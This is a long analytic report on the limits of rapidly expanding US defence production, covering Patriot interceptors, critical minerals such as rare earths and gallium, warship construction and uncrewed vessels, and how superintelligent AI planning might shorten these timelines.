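Single-source suppliers are common throughout the industry. An official study of 35 important munitions found that 98 per cent of the critical components made by lower-level suppliers came from a single source, as Loidolt (2025) reports in *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production*. The government also has only one plant for howitzer barrels, and it can't keep up with demand, according to Peck (2026), in *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand*. Some munitions also depend on scarce minerals such as antimony.

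### Patriot interceptors

The PAC-3 MSE, the newest interceptor for the Patriot air defence system, costs about $4 million and is far more complicated than a shell. Its main motor burns in two pulses, and small extra motors steer it. Yet its output has grown about as fast as that of shells. Lockheed Martin delivered 620 in 2025, after raising production by more than 60 per cent in two years, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin to Bring PAC-3 MSE Interceptor’s Production to 2,000 per Year* (2026). At that rate, output doubles about every three years.

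In November 2025 a Lockheed executive still projected output of 750 PAC-3 MSE missiles a year by 2027, according to Shephard's *Lockheed’s deal to triple PAC-3 MSE production opens doors to portfolio boost*. Two months later Lockheed Martin (2026) announced a seven-year agreement to raise capacity from about 600 a year to 2,000. The company aims to reach that rate by the end of 2030, and the government will cover some of its expansion costs if plans change, according to StratPost's *Lockheed Martin to triple Patriot PAC-3 missile production*. The earlier projection implied annual growth of about 10 per cent from the 2025 level, and the new target implies about 26 per cent. A long-term commitment from the customer was enough to raise planned production, without any advance in design.

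It is uncertain whether Lockheed can meet the new target, which would only continue the recent pace of doubling in three years, but from a larger base. Money is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Lockheed Martin (2026) announced a multiyear award worth up to $58.62 billion in July 2026.

Demand has grown much faster than output. According to FPRI's *Scaling Patriot Production* (2026), coalition forces fired at least 1,700 Patriot interceptors in five weeks of the 2026 Iran war. Replacing them would take nearly three years at 600 a year. *L3Harris gets $4.7 billion deal to help boost Patriot interceptor production* (Giangreco, 2026) reports that the Army and Navy requested 341 PAC-3 MSEs in the 2026 budget and 3,203 in the 2027 budget. At its 2025 rate, Lockheed would need five years to fill the 2027 request alone.

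L3Harris, which makes the motors, broke ground on two plants in Arkansas in June 2026 and expects both to be operating by 2027. Even if they opened at the end of that year, Lockheed's target date would still be three years away, so building the motor plants accounts for only part of the wait. The plants must also reach full output, and the makers of seekers and other parts must expand. Lockheed had to work through shortages of both seekers and motors during the earlier increase.

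### Orders placed before the war

Loidolt, a researcher at the US National Defense University, compared four missiles that the United States sent to Ukraine. All four belong to Army programmes, and officials or manufacturers wanted to speed up production of each.

| Missile | Purchases before 2022 | Production, 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Stinger (anti-aircraft) | No American orders for 18 years | Stagnated |
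| Javelin (anti-tank) | Line only minimally active | Up 14 per cent |
| GMLRS (guided rocket) | Over 26,000 from 2017 to 2021 | Up 40 per cent |
| PAC-3 MSE (interceptor) | Over 1,000 from 2015 to 2021 | Up more than 100 per cent |

The Stinger shows most clearly that money could do little at short notice. The Pentagon placed a contract order within 20 days of receiving the funds in May 2022. But suppliers no longer sold several parts of the seeker, so engineers had to redesign them, and most of the people who knew how to assemble the missile by hand had retired. Officials and the manufacturer came to expect no deliveries from that order before mid-2026, four years after the Pentagon placed it.

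Managers of the busier programmes had faced such problems earlier. The GMLRS team bought a lifetime supply of certain chips before they went out of production, and by 2021 it had begun setting up a second supplier of rocket motors. Lockheed started enlarging its PAC-3 plant in 2019 and finished in late 2022. The growth that followed the start of the war came largely from decisions made before it.

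Four missiles are too few to prove the point, and Loidolt notes that they are not a random sample. The Army may have given its favourite programmes both more orders and better managers. Order size also can't be the whole explanation, since GMLRS had far more orders than the PAC-3 but its production grew less.

Mark Cancian, a defence analyst interviewed in Federal News Network's *Closing the missile gap in munitions manufacturing* (2026), also thinks steady orders matter. He expects stocks of the JASSM cruise missile to recover fairly quickly because the military has bought it steadily for years. He expects Patriot and some other missiles to take four or five years because the military had not bought them in large numbers. Loidolt treats Patriot as the success story because he is looking at production, which doubled from a low base. Cancian is looking at stocks, and the Iran war used up interceptors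 far faster than even the larger industry could replace them.

Firms have good reason to wait for orders. CSIS's *Reviving the Arsenal of Democracy* found that defence contractors had not risked investing in extra capacity without clear targets and signed contracts. A government that expects superintelligence in a few years could place those orders now, which superintelligence would arrive too late to do.

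### Which delays better design or planning could remove

| Source of delay | Example | What might shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical processes | About a week to cure a motor | New propellants, after testing |
| New plants and tooling | Motor plants in Arkansas, a year or more | Faster construction, or designs that suit existing machines |
| Late or uncertain orders | Stinger, 18 years without American orders | Steady orders and stocks of parts before a crisis |
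| Rules | Stinger contract order, 20 days | Little left to save on contracting |

The physical processes take days or weeks, but the programmes slipped by years. New plants, cold production lines and failed machinery caused much more of the delay than the physical processes did. People cause many of these delays and better managers could prevent some of them, so the evidence favours the fast view more than Lavelle's emphasis on physical limits might suggest.

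AI could probably help soonest with redesign. When a chip goes out of production, engineers have to find another and fit the guidance system around it, and AI could do most of that work quickly. Testers would then have to approve the new part. Better planning could also keep forging and filling capacity matched, and warn a government which of its suppliers was about to fail. Such planning requires information the Pentagon often lacks. By one estimate that Loidolt cites, rocket motors alone may depend on 1,000 lower-level suppliers. Some munitions suppliers are abroad, and officials have limited knowledge of what they can make.

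Peddicord, Davis and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Defense Industrial Base Is Not Maxed Out* that a lack of supplier capacity is only part of the problem, and that the industry is badly organised for rapid growth. Their firm, Boston Consulting Group, sells advice on such problems, so it has an interest in finding them. But their description fits the Scranton plant, which had presses and decades of experience yet fell 20,000 shells a month short because of trouble upgrading its equipment.

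Longer working hours could also raise missile output before any new plant opens, as they could have in the wartime aircraft plants, but only if suppliers keep up. The Javelin's suppliers did not. According to Army data, the maximum output of its existing facilities fell after 2022, when its motor manufacturer ran into supply problems of its own.

Relaxing contracting rules had mixed results. Congress let the Pentagon award contracts for Ukraine without competition and let work start before the two sides had agreed on terms. This helped the Army order Stingers within weeks, but also helped it order three unproven production lines for Mesquite. ProPublica suggests that a competition might have exposed the lines' flaws. Waiving rules seems safest when the manufacturer already has a working process, as Ventec did with its ventilators.

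The shell programme gives a rough measure of what flawless management could have achieved. The Army ordered the first Mesquite line in November 2022 and wanted 100,000 shells a month by October 2025. AI managers carrying out that plan without mistakes would still have taken 35 months, almost twice an eighteen-month lead. To go faster, they would have needed a different plan, with more presses from the start or a shell that more factories could make.

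### What a more determined state could do

All these surges took place in a country whose civilian economy carried on as usual. Loidolt's definition of a surge excludes mobilising that economy. The $4.5 billion for shells, spread over several years, equals about 0.015 per cent of one year's American GDP. Aircraft took a much larger share of GDP in the Second World War, and their output grew several times faster than shell output has since 2022. A three-year doubling is therefore a poor guide to how fast a government could expand munitions production in an emergency, even without AI.

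More effort would not remove every delay. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), which uses autonomous drones as its example, concludes that total war against an equal opponent would lower most barriers but leave some industrial ones that nobody could remove overnight. American planners in Proud Saber, a 1982 mobilisation exercise, reached the gloomier conclusion that a six-month surge would raise production only negligibly, because of parts with long lead times, too little specialised equipment and suppliers with no competitor.

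Human planners did that exercise on paper and assumed the factories that existed at the time. Superintelligence could direct the building of a second ammonium perchlorate plant, and a government at war could provide the land, steel and workers immediately. But until that plant opened, missile makers would have only the first plant's output and any government stockpile.

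## Critical minerals and specialty materials

A second ammonium perchlorate plant could use cheap, common raw materials. Other parts of a missile need metals, such as the rare earths in its electric motors and the gallium in its radar, that come from only a few places. Such a metal could run short because too little good ore is left in the ground, there are too few mines, or too few plants can refine the ore and turn the metal into parts.

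### Whether good ore would run out

Miners tend to dig the richest deposits first, so the grade of the ore (the share that is metal) falls over time. Binder has estimated how much this would slow an automated economy. To get a tonne of metal from ore of half the grade, a mine must dig and crush twice as much rock, so he assumes it needs twice as much capital. Smelting costs stay the same, because mills first concentrate the ore to a standard grade.

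Falling ore grades matter most for copper. Nearly all of the roughly 800 million tonnes of copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and equipment would take about 800 million tonnes more. The table shows how Binder's estimates change as the economy grows.

| Size of the economy | Grade of the poorest copper ore in use | Mining capital per tonne, relative to today |
|---|---|---|
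| Today | 0.5% | 1 |
| Twice as large | 0.37% | 1.35 |
| Five times as large | 0.25% | 2 |
| Ten times as large | 0.15% | 3.3 |

Mines that need more capital would slow growth only slightly, because mining makes up only about 4 per cent of the supply chain for new capital goods. Most of the metal in those goods is iron, whose ores vary little in grade. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed two to three times as much capital, Binder's estimate of the growth rate at emergency hours would fall from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year. That would lengthen the 11-month doubling time by about a week. Binder considers even this too pessimistic, because manufacturers would switch to more common metals. For example, an aluminium cable carries the same current as a copper one at half the weight.

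The estimate no longer holds after several doublings. Below a grade of about 0.1 per cent, copper doesn't form separate grains that a mill can sort from the rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Oil would run short sooner. One doubling of the capital stock would use 700 to 1,000 billion of the remaining 1,500 billion recoverable barrels, though gas and coal would last much longer.

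Neither limit would matter in a buildup lasting a few years. But Binder's calculation covers the capital a mine needs, not the time it takes to open one.

### How long mines and refineries take to open

Manalo (2026), in *From Discovery to Delay*, studied 232 mines and mining projects and found an average of 16 years from discovery to production. An earlier version, Manalo (2025), *From 6 years to 18 years*, gives a figure for recently opened mines, and S&P Global's *United States Ranks Next to Last in Development Time for New Mines* (2024) gives one for American mines.

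| Group of mines | Average years from discovery to production |
|---|---|
| 203 operating mines | 14 |
| Mines that opened between 2020 and 2024 | 17.8 |
| 29 planned mines with feasibility studies | nearly 30 |
| Mines in the United States | 29 |

Mines that opened in the 1990s took only about six years to go from discovery to opening, but the sample may exaggerate the slowdown. The 2026 version covers only deposits discovered since 1990, so any mine in it that opened in the 1990s must have taken less than ten years.

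The averages also overstate how long a government in a hurry would have to wait. Exploration, permits and finance take up most of the time, and construction often takes only two or three years. A government could start with deposits that companies have already explored and override the permit process, which Manalo identifies as the main cause of current delays. Some deposits would still be slow to develop. The Resolution copper project in Arizona received its main federal environmental approval in March 2026, but production may not start until the mid-2030s. State permits and lawsuits could account for part of that wait, but the ore also lies a kilometre underground.

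Langford, writing for a mining trade site, says refineries can often open in about half the time a mine takes, which suggests roughly eight years. Magnet plants can be quicker. The American company MP Materials broke ground on one in Fort Worth, Texas, in 2022, and the plant was among several that started operating in 2025.

Specialised equipment causes much of the delay. Outside China, few firms make the machines that separate rare earths or cast magnet alloys, and buyers can wait several years for them, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) explains that operators must then adjust the process until the product passes customers' tests, which is often slow too. Refiners of copper, lithium and rare earths also need sulphuric acid, which is made from sulphur. The 2026 war in the Middle East cut the supply of sulphur by closing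 the Strait of Hormuz.

Superintelligence could probably help most with know-how. The IEA says countries outside China have gaps in their basic data on how rare earths separate and in their practical knowledge of magnet making. AI could fill some of these gaps by running many small experiments, but someone would still have to build the machines.

### Rare-earth magnets

Rare earths are a group of 17 chemically similar metals. Magnets made with neodymium are among the strongest available, so a small motor that uses them can move a missile's fins with great force. Adding dysprosium or terbium helps the magnets keep their magnetism when hot.

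China's share of supply rises at each stage of production. In 2024 it mined 60 per cent of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91 per cent and made 94 per cent of the magnets. Separating heavier rare earths, such as dysprosium, can take up to 40 times as many steps as separating lighter ones, according to the IEA's *Rare earth elements*.

In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven heavier rare earths and for magnets containing them. Exports fell sharply for two months, and some carmakers cut or stopped production. Exports recovered once China granted licences. In October China announced much wider controls, including on foreign products containing Chinese rare earths, but it suspended them in November after a summit with the United States. It has extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls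 until January* (2026).

The White House said that China would issue general licences, which would in effect remove the April controls (Fortune, 2025). But a year later, exporters still needed a separate licence for each case, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

The IEA estimates that using non-Chinese suppliers to meet demand outside China would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years. An arms race could easily justify that sum. The United States could meet about 95 per cent of its demand for the four main magnet metals by 2030 if every planned project opens on time, according to a Reuters analysis in Vinachem's *US set to narrow its rare earth gap, others not so much* (2025). China would still dominate the processing of heavy rare earths.

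Missiles need few magnets. If each cruise missile contained 2 kilograms of magnets, building 8,000 a year would take 16 tonnes, while the IEA expects the Fort Worth plant alone to make about 2,100 tonnes in 2035. Robots could need far more. At 3 kilograms each, the million robots a month in *AI 2027* would take 36,000 tonnes a year, nearly two-thirds of the expected 2035 output of all existing and announced plants outside China. A magnet shortage would therefore probably slow production of the robots that build the factories long before it limited missile production.

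### Gallium and antimony

Military radars increasingly use gallium nitride chips, which handle high power in a small space. China produced 99 per cent of the world's refined gallium in 2023, according to figures from the consultancy Project Blue in *China lifts export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to US*. China also mined almost half of the world's antimony, which ammunition makers use in primers, the small charges that set off a cartridge.

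China restricted gallium exports in 2023 and generally banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in 2024. It suspended that ban in November 2025 and later extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that a separate ban on exports to American military users or for military purposes stayed in force throughout. So the suspension helped civilian buyers more than weapons makers. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* reports that American firms still have trouble getting Chinese gallium, which has caused difficulties for some defence production lines.

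The military ban did not stop production altogether. Lockheed delivered more Patriot interceptors in 2025 than in 2024, presumably because its suppliers had stocks or found other sources. This is some evidence that firms can cope with a ban for a year, but they might not be able to if they were trying to triple output.

Refiners extract most gallium from the liquid left when they turn bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium. A government could therefore increase supply without a new mine by paying existing alumina plants to add extraction equipment. Purifying the metal for chips is harder because, according to the IEA, only one or two specialised firms supply the equipment.

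Antimony is easier to buy outside China because about half of it already comes from other countries. Expanding total supply could require new mines, although some smelters recover antimony while processing lead. Smelters also recover germanium, which is used in infrared lenses, from zinc ores. Many smelters outside China are in financial trouble, and the IEA warns that supply could become even more concentrated. Keeping a smelter open would probably be much quicker than replacing it. The markets for these metals are so small that a few new projects could increase supply substantially.

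A Chinese buildup would hardly face these shortages. China could start with most of the world's magnet plants and gallium refineries, while its rivals would have to build their own or rely on stockpiles.

### Why a cheap material can stop a production line

Rare earths make up less than 1 per cent of a car's value, and tripling their price would raise the cost of a car by only 0.1 per cent. Yet carmakers stopped production in 2025 because they could not get magnets at all. In the short run, a missile maker with no stock of magnets and no substitute for them would have to stop too.

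The IEA estimates that full enforcement of the October 2025 controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. This is an upper estimate of the damage, since firms would adapt in some ways, but it is more than a hundred times the $60 billion needed for new supply.

Over a decade, the low cost of the material becomes an advantage. Suppose a $218,000 missile contains rare earths worth $200. A government that paid ten times the usual price for them to support a new refinery would raise the missile's cost by less than 1 per cent. It could also afford to run several projects at once in case some failed. Binder's model captures this longer-run case but not the short-run one, because its industry categories are too broad to show a shortage of dysprosium alone.

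### Stocks, recycling and redesign

A stockpile is the simplest way to cover the years before a new refinery opens. The IEA puts the net cost of stockpiling 11 high-risk materials at under $900 million a year for all countries outside the dominant suppliers. The United States announced a $12 billion stockpiling plan in February 2026, according to Industrial Info. Stocks of finished alloys or magnets would help more than stocks of ore, which would still need refining.

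A stock lasts much longer if the government reserves it for weapons. Suppose weapons makers use 5 per cent of the rare earths a country consumes, and the country has stockpiled enough for one year of total use. The stock would supply weapons makers for 20 years at their present output, or four years if output rose fivefold. Diverting new supplies from civilian firms has the same effect, but the country would make fewer cars and appliances.

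To divert materials well, a government has to know which parts contain them. A US executive order of July 2026 requires more detailed maps of defence supply chains, but most of its wider demands on contractors will not take effect until officials write new rules, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Defense Supply Chains, Critical Materials* (Sopcisak, Leibham and colleagues, 2026).

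Recycling would help less in the short run. The IEA thinks it could reduce the need for newly mined magnet metals by 35 per cent in 2050, with most of the saving coming from factory scrap. Nearly all of that scrap is now in China, where the magnets are made. Discarded electronics and electrical goods contain about 50,000 tonnes of rare earths, but the magnets are small and hard to remove. Cheap robots could make them easier to recover, because much of the difficulty is in taking the products apart.

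Redesign has a better record. After China restricted exports in 2010, Japan's government and manufacturers together reduced the country's demand for rare earths by 30 per cent. S&P Global reports that a major magnet buyer has recently stopped using heavy rare earths, citing the head of MP Materials, which sells lighter ones. Such changes are harder for parts that run hot. Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths but store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy as rare-earth magnets, so a missile designer might have to make room for a much larger electric motor.

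### Materials discovered with AI

AI could also look for materials that avoid scarce elements. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (2025), by Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues at Microsoft, describes MatterGen, a system that proposes crystals with properties the user specifies. The researchers used it to suggest magnetic materials made from elements whose supply is less concentrated, but they checked those suggestions only by computer.

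A laboratory did make a sample of one of the system's other proposals, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, though this is far short of industrial production. The researchers had asked the system for a material with a certain resistance to compression, and the sample came within 20 per cent of that target. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt later argued that the oxide was not new, because other chemists had described it in 1972 and it was in the system's training data.

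A factory needs a process that makes tonnes of a new material at consistent quality, and a weapons maker then has to test the parts. The IEA calls the move from laboratory to commercial production a major hurdle. The time this takes varies widely. Neodymium magnets went from invention to commercial production in about three years in the 1980s, helped by manufacturers' experience with similar powder-based magnets. Binder notes that titanium producers still use an old, energy-intensive process because every attempt to replace it has failed.

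AI could shorten the search for new materials and choose ones that suit existing equipment. But if a new magnet took as long to commercialise as the neodymium magnet did, a state that discovered it on the first day of an eighteen-month lead would not have its first commercial batch by the time the lead ended.

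## Warship construction

American shipyards take nine or ten years to build a destroyer or a submarine. A state that ordered one at the start of an eighteen-month lead would receive it years after the lead ended. Warships are therefore the hardest case for a rapid AI-assisted buildup. The US Navy has begun to use AI planning software in its submarine yards, which offers an early test of whether AI can speed up construction.

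### How a yard builds a submarine or destroyer

The Navy first orders the parts that take longest to make. A nuclear submarine needs a reactor, heavy forgings, turbine generators, pumps and valves, and the Navy may order some of these years before the yard starts building the hull. A destroyer needs gas turbines, gears, radars and missile launchers.

The yard builds the vessel in sections called modules. For a submarine, workers bend thick steel plate into rings, weld the rings into cylinders, and slide in decks that already carry machinery, pipes and cables. Destroyers start as steel blocks that workers fit out in a similar way. According to an old shipbuilders' rule of thumb, a job that takes one hour in a workshop takes three in a module and eight in the finished hull, where people have to carry tools through hatches and work around each other.

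After welders join the modules, engineers test whole systems. They start the reactor on a submarine, or switch on the radars, computers and launchers that make up a destroyer's combat system. The crew practises running the vessel at the pier and then takes it to sea for trials. Submarines usually need another eight to twelve months of yard work after delivery, according to *U.S. Submarine Industrial Base Cuts Delays by 40%* (Gossrow, 2026).

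Different yards can build modules at the same time. Austal, for example, builds and fits out submarine sections and sends them by barge to Electric Boat in Connecticut, one of the two yards that assemble American submarines. But the assembly yard can't finish joining the hull until the last module arrives, and sea trials can't begin until the system tests are done.

### The critical path

A project's critical path is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. Suppose a submarine needs 24 months for its long-lead parts, then 30 to build four modules side by side, 8 to join them, 12 for system tests and 4 for sea trials. Its critical path is 78 months long.

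| Change | Months to delivery |
|---|---|
| None | 78 |
| Three of the four modules finish six months early | 78 |
| One module waits six months for a valve | 84 |
| All four modules take half as long | 63 |
| Every step takes half as long | 39 |

One late valve delays the whole boat, even if the shipyard finishes three modules early. If superintelligence halved the time needed for every step, the boat would still take more than three years to build, over twice the length of an eighteen-month lead.

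A shorter critical path also doesn't necessarily mean more boats per year:

boats under construction = boats finished per year × years to build each one.

A yard that finishes one submarine a year and takes ten years to build each has ten in progress. If its managers put the same workers on five boats, each might take five years, but the yard would still finish one a year. To finish more, it would need extra labour or fewer hours of work per boat. In the first two years of a buildup, nearly all the additional submarines would have to come from hulls already in the yards, so a superintelligent manager could help most by finishing those sooner.

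### American delivery rates

The table gives average build times from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses spending for Congress. Its naval analyst presented them in April 2026 in *Challenges Facing the Navy’s and Coast Guard’s Shipbuilding Programs* (Labs 2026).

| Type of ship | Earlier build time, years | Current build time, years |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carrier | 8 | 11 |
| Attack submarine | 6 | 10 |
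| Destroyer | 5 | 9 |
| Amphibious assault ship | 5 | 9 |
| Supply ship | 4 | 5 |

A later CBO study puts the average for destroyers at about 11 years, according to WorkBoat.

Virginia-class attack submarines are on average four years behind their contract delivery dates. For most of the past decade the Navy ordered two a year, but the yards built an average of 1.1 a year over the two years to April 2026. Labs estimates that the fleet would have more than 300 ships today if yards still built at their earlier speed.

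The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found that warship delays were getting worse. Delays to the newest version of the DDG-51 destroyer ranged from 8 to 33 months in 2025 and from 22 to 58 months in 2026 (Oakley 2026, *Navy and Coast Guard Shipbuilding*). The first Columbia-class ballistic missile submarine, the Navy's top priority, is at least 18 months late.

### Why the yards slowed down

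Labs thinks workforce problems are probably the largest cause in recent years. Experienced workers have retired, and yards have struggled to hire and keep new ones. About 70 per cent of the suppliers of critical submarine components have no competitor, so trouble at one firm can hold up every boat. Other suppliers are keeping up. BAE Systems already makes propulsors, the units that drive the boats through the water, at the Navy's target rate of two sets a year, according to *BAE Systems nets $138M deal for Virginia-class submarine propulsors* (Bahtic, 2026). Making them faster would therefore add no submarines.

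Spending has been slow to produce results. The Department of Defense has invested more than $10 billion in the submarine industry since 2018, and Oakley reports that the department still doesn't know how much more the industry needs.

Unfinished designs are the cause of delay that AI could most easily remove. The Navy ordered six Constellation-class frigates before completing the basic design. More than three years after construction began, the functional design was still only 87 per cent complete. The ship had grown from 7,300 to more than 7,800 tons, and the first one was about three years late. The Navy cancelled four of the six in November 2025. Because unfinished design work was delaying the ships, AI that completed the design before construction began could have saved years.

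Oakley reports that commercial firms usually design and deliver large, complex ships within about four years of signing a contract, while new types of Navy ship commonly take more than ten. Four years may be too short for a vessel with a reactor or a combat system. But American yards built destroyers and submarines in five or six years in the 2000s, without AI, so better management and a steadier workforce might eventually cut today's build times by about four years.

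### What the ratio of Chinese to American capacity measures

Comparisons of Chinese and American shipbuilding capacity often cite a ratio of 232 to 1. The figure comes from a US Office of Naval Intelligence slide that circulated in 2023, which put China's capacity at about 23.2 million tons and America's at less than 100,000.

These totals mainly reflect merchant ships and appear to be in gross tons, which measure a ship's enclosed volume rather than its weight. A single large bulk carrier, which is mostly empty hold, measures about 90,000 gross tons, nearly the entire American total. The American figure also seems to leave out most naval work. CBO spreads each Navy ship's weight over the years it takes to build and gets 123,000 tons for 2024.

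The gap in warships is much smaller. Over roughly the past decade, China has launched about two destroyers for every American one. In its 2024 report on China's armed forces, the Pentagon counted more than 370 ships and submarines in the Chinese navy and expected 435 by 2030, which implies growth of less than 3 per cent a year. That is far from doubling every year, though China could presumably build faster if it chose to.

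The ratio is a better guide to what China could do in an emergency. Several of its large yards build merchant ships and warships on the same site, so they could switch cranes, docks and welders to warships. That would help most with transports, landing ships and simple frigates, and least with nuclear submarines, because nearly all of China's come from one yard, at Huludao. If AI raised productivity by the same percentage in both countries' yards, China would gain far more tonnage.

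### AI planning software in the yards

In December 2025 the U.S. Navy announced a two-year, $448 million contract with the software company Palantir for Ship OS, a set of AI tools for shipyards and their suppliers. Breaking Defense's *Navy, Palantir unveil ShipOS in a bid to boost nuclear sub production* (2025) reports the Navy's claim that a trial at Electric Boat cut submarine schedule planning from 160 hours of manual work to under 10 minutes. The Navy also says the time for material reviews at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, which repairs submarines, fell from weeks to less than an hour.

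The claimed speed-up is nearly a thousandfold, but it applies only to scheduling, which is a small part of the work. American yards and their partners put nearly 29 million hours into submarine construction in 2026, according to Gossrow. Even if Electric Boat had redone its schedule by hand every day of the year, the software would save about 58,000 hours, or 0.2 per cent of that total. The Navy put the actual savings from its trials at hundreds of hours, according to The Maritime Executive.

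Fast planning is worth more than the planning hours it saves, though. If a pump arrives late, a yard that can redo its schedule in ten minutes can move its welders to other work the same morning. Over a year, this could prevent a lot of idle time. The software could also show managers early which part will hold up a module.

The contract's targets for physical work are far more modest than a thousandfold speed-up. Palantir's payments depend heavily on results, and officials gave the example of cutting one valve's delivery time from 12 months to 10. If that valve were on the critical path, the boat would arrive at most two months sooner.

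Submarine output has barely changed since the announcement. In June 2025, GAO found that the yards were building Virginia-class submarines at a rate of one a year. By October 2026 the rate was still 1.1 to 1.2, according to Shephard's *Anduril’s $6.6bn wager on fixing America’s submarine bottleneck*. This is weak evidence against Ship OS, because the contract is only a year old and most of the work on the boats now nearing completion was done before it began.

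For the same reason, a good year for deliveries would be weak evidence in its favour. The Navy accepted two Virginias in 2025, both more than three years late, and in November 2026 it expected two more within two months. Gossrow notes that this would make four in 14 months. That is far above the yards' long-run pace, mostly because old, late boats are finishing close together.

Hours spent on submarine construction rose by about 30 per cent in 2026, from 22 million. If output per hour held steady and Virginia-class boats kept their share of the hours, production would eventually rise from 1.1 Virginias a year to about 1.4. Total delays in submarine maintenance fell from 1,400 days in fiscal year 2024 to 800 in 2025 and 500 in 2026, but more than half of that fall came before the Ship OS contract. Vice Admiral Rob Gaucher, who runs the Navy's submarine programmes, attributes the improvement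 to measures such as stockpiling spare parts and certifying suppliers faster. The results suggest that better management can speed up physical work within a year or two, at least in repair yards.

New software can also cause delays. Problems with a digital design tool at Electric Boat once threatened the schedule for the first Columbia-class submarine, according to a GAO report covered by Defense Daily.

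The Navy has asked companies how they would use what it calls "Super Intelligence" to help design its next attack submarine, the SSN(X), with proposals due on 7 December 2026 (Shephard's *US Navy opens SSN(X) design competition*). It doesn't expect to buy the first boat until 2040 (Shephard's *US Navy weighs "Super Intelligence" role in designing a quieter SSN(X)*), and at today's build times that boat would arrive around 2050. A design finished in a month would bring delivery forward only if the Navy also found the money and yard space to start building earlier.

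### More yards and simpler ships

The Navy aims to receive two Virginia-class submarines and one Columbia-class submarine a year by 2031 or 2032. *US Navy's 'Sub Tsar' Unveils Four-Pillar Plan to Accelerate Submarine Deliveries* (Willett, 2026) describes Gaucher's plan, which freezes the Virginia design except for changes needed for safety or urgent military reasons. The plan also moves work to other firms, so that modules reach the two assembly yards already fitted out.

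One of those firms will be Anduril, the maker of the Barracuda missile. It plans to build a $6.6 billion plant near Baltimore to make submarine parts and, later, large hull sections. Its managers want to use software to break complex jobs into simpler tasks that less experienced workers can do. But the company doesn't expect the plant to start operating until 2030 (Harper, 2026, *White House, Anduril announce plans for new ‘software-defined’ shipyard*). A smaller site in California will start sooner, making simpler items such as torpedo tubes.

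Allied yards already have the docks and the workers. Finnish companies build about 60 per cent of the world's icebreakers, and the US Coast Guard ordered two from a Finnish yard because it expected faster delivery. South Korea's latest destroyer uses the same Aegis combat system as American ones and took about five years from contract to delivery. American law generally bars the Navy from building ships abroad, though the president can make exceptions. Nuclear submarines are harder to outsource because among America's allies only Britain and France build them, and both need their yards for their own fleets.

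Simpler ships would also reduce shipyards' workload. The Navy is replacing the Constellation with the FF(X), a frigate based on an existing Coast Guard cutter and about 40 per cent lighter. If it bought 80 of them, the industry would have to build 264,000 fewer tons, Labs calculates, and yards that don't currently build for the Navy could take part. Those yards would still need time to learn, and a smaller ship has less room for missiles, fuel and radar.

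A larger hull is sometimes easier to build because, as Labs explains, the extra space lets designers run pipes and cables in straighter lines, which take less labour to install. AI designers could look for thousands of such savings. However, the Navy's other plans would add to the yards' work. It wants 15 nuclear-powered battleships at an average of $18 billion each, according to CBO's *The Navy's New Battleship Program*.

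Repair could add usable submarines sooner than new construction. The Navy has 48 attack submarines, a third of which are in maintenance or waiting for it, so it can deploy at most 32. If it met its goal of keeping only a fifth in maintenance or waiting, it could deploy up to 38. At the current rate, building six more boats would take over five years. More dry docks would help if boats are waiting for space, but not if the docks lack workers or parts. New docks also take years to build. The Navy expected one at Pearl Harbor to take more than four years when it signed the main contract in 2023.

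### Uncrewed vessels

A state could avoid the large yards by building many small uncrewed vessels. Boatyards that could not build a destroyer can make them, and dozens of yards can work at once. The table shows how long three American examples took.

| Vessel | Contract | Finished | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defiant, surface vessel | August 2022 | February 2025 | 30 |
| Seahawk, surface vessel | December 2017 | April 2021 | 40 |
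| Orca, large submarine | February 2019 | December 2023 | 58 |

These times include design work, and all three vessels were early examples of their type. Later copies should be quicker to build, and AI could shorten the design stage. Even so, none of the three was ready within eighteen months, and Orca arrived about three years late.

Smaller craft can be built much faster. Ukraine attacked the Russian fleet at Sevastopol with explosive drone boats eight months after the 2022 invasion. Such boats have since sunk several warships and helped drive much of the fleet from the western Black Sea. Small drones can evidently replace larger warships in keeping an enemy's ships away from a nearby coast. Boats for the western Pacific would need more fuel and sturdier hulls, which would make them slower to build.

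Medium-sized vessels could carry missiles for a crewed fleet. A recent American destroyer has 96 launch cells, and the Navy has tested a container with four cells on an uncrewed ship. Twenty-four vessels with one container each could carry as many missiles as a destroyer, if the state had enough missiles. The vessels could also scout, act as decoys or hunt for mines.

Small uncrewed vessels can't yet do everything a destroyer does. A vessel of a few hundred tons lacks the space and electrical power for the large radars that track ballistic missiles, and it has no crew to repair damage or board a suspicious ship. Battery-powered submarines such as Orca can't match a nuclear submarine's speed or stay under water for months as it can. The US Navy first sent an uncrewed surface vessel to sea with a carrier strike group in October 2026. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership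 goes down?* points out that such vessels may be of little use if the enemy sinks the crewed ship that controls them.

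## Robots and AI-guided workers in skilled trades

American submarine and destroyer yards are short of experienced workers, and this shortage is probably the largest cause of their recent delays. Robots might do some of the work that the yards lack people for, and AI might guide novices through jobs that now take years to learn. Either could also help the plants that make missiles, shells and machine tools.

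### How many workers the yards need

In January 2026, Navy Secretary John Phelan said that shipbuilders and their suppliers would need to hire about 250,000 skilled workers over the next decade, according to Naval News' *US Navy Seeks to hire 250,000 New Dockyard Workers*. The Navy's 2023 estimate was 100,000. A Navy official put the yearly figure at about 25,000 in Defense Daily's *Maritime Industrial Base Requires 25,000 New Trade Workers Annually, Navy Says*.

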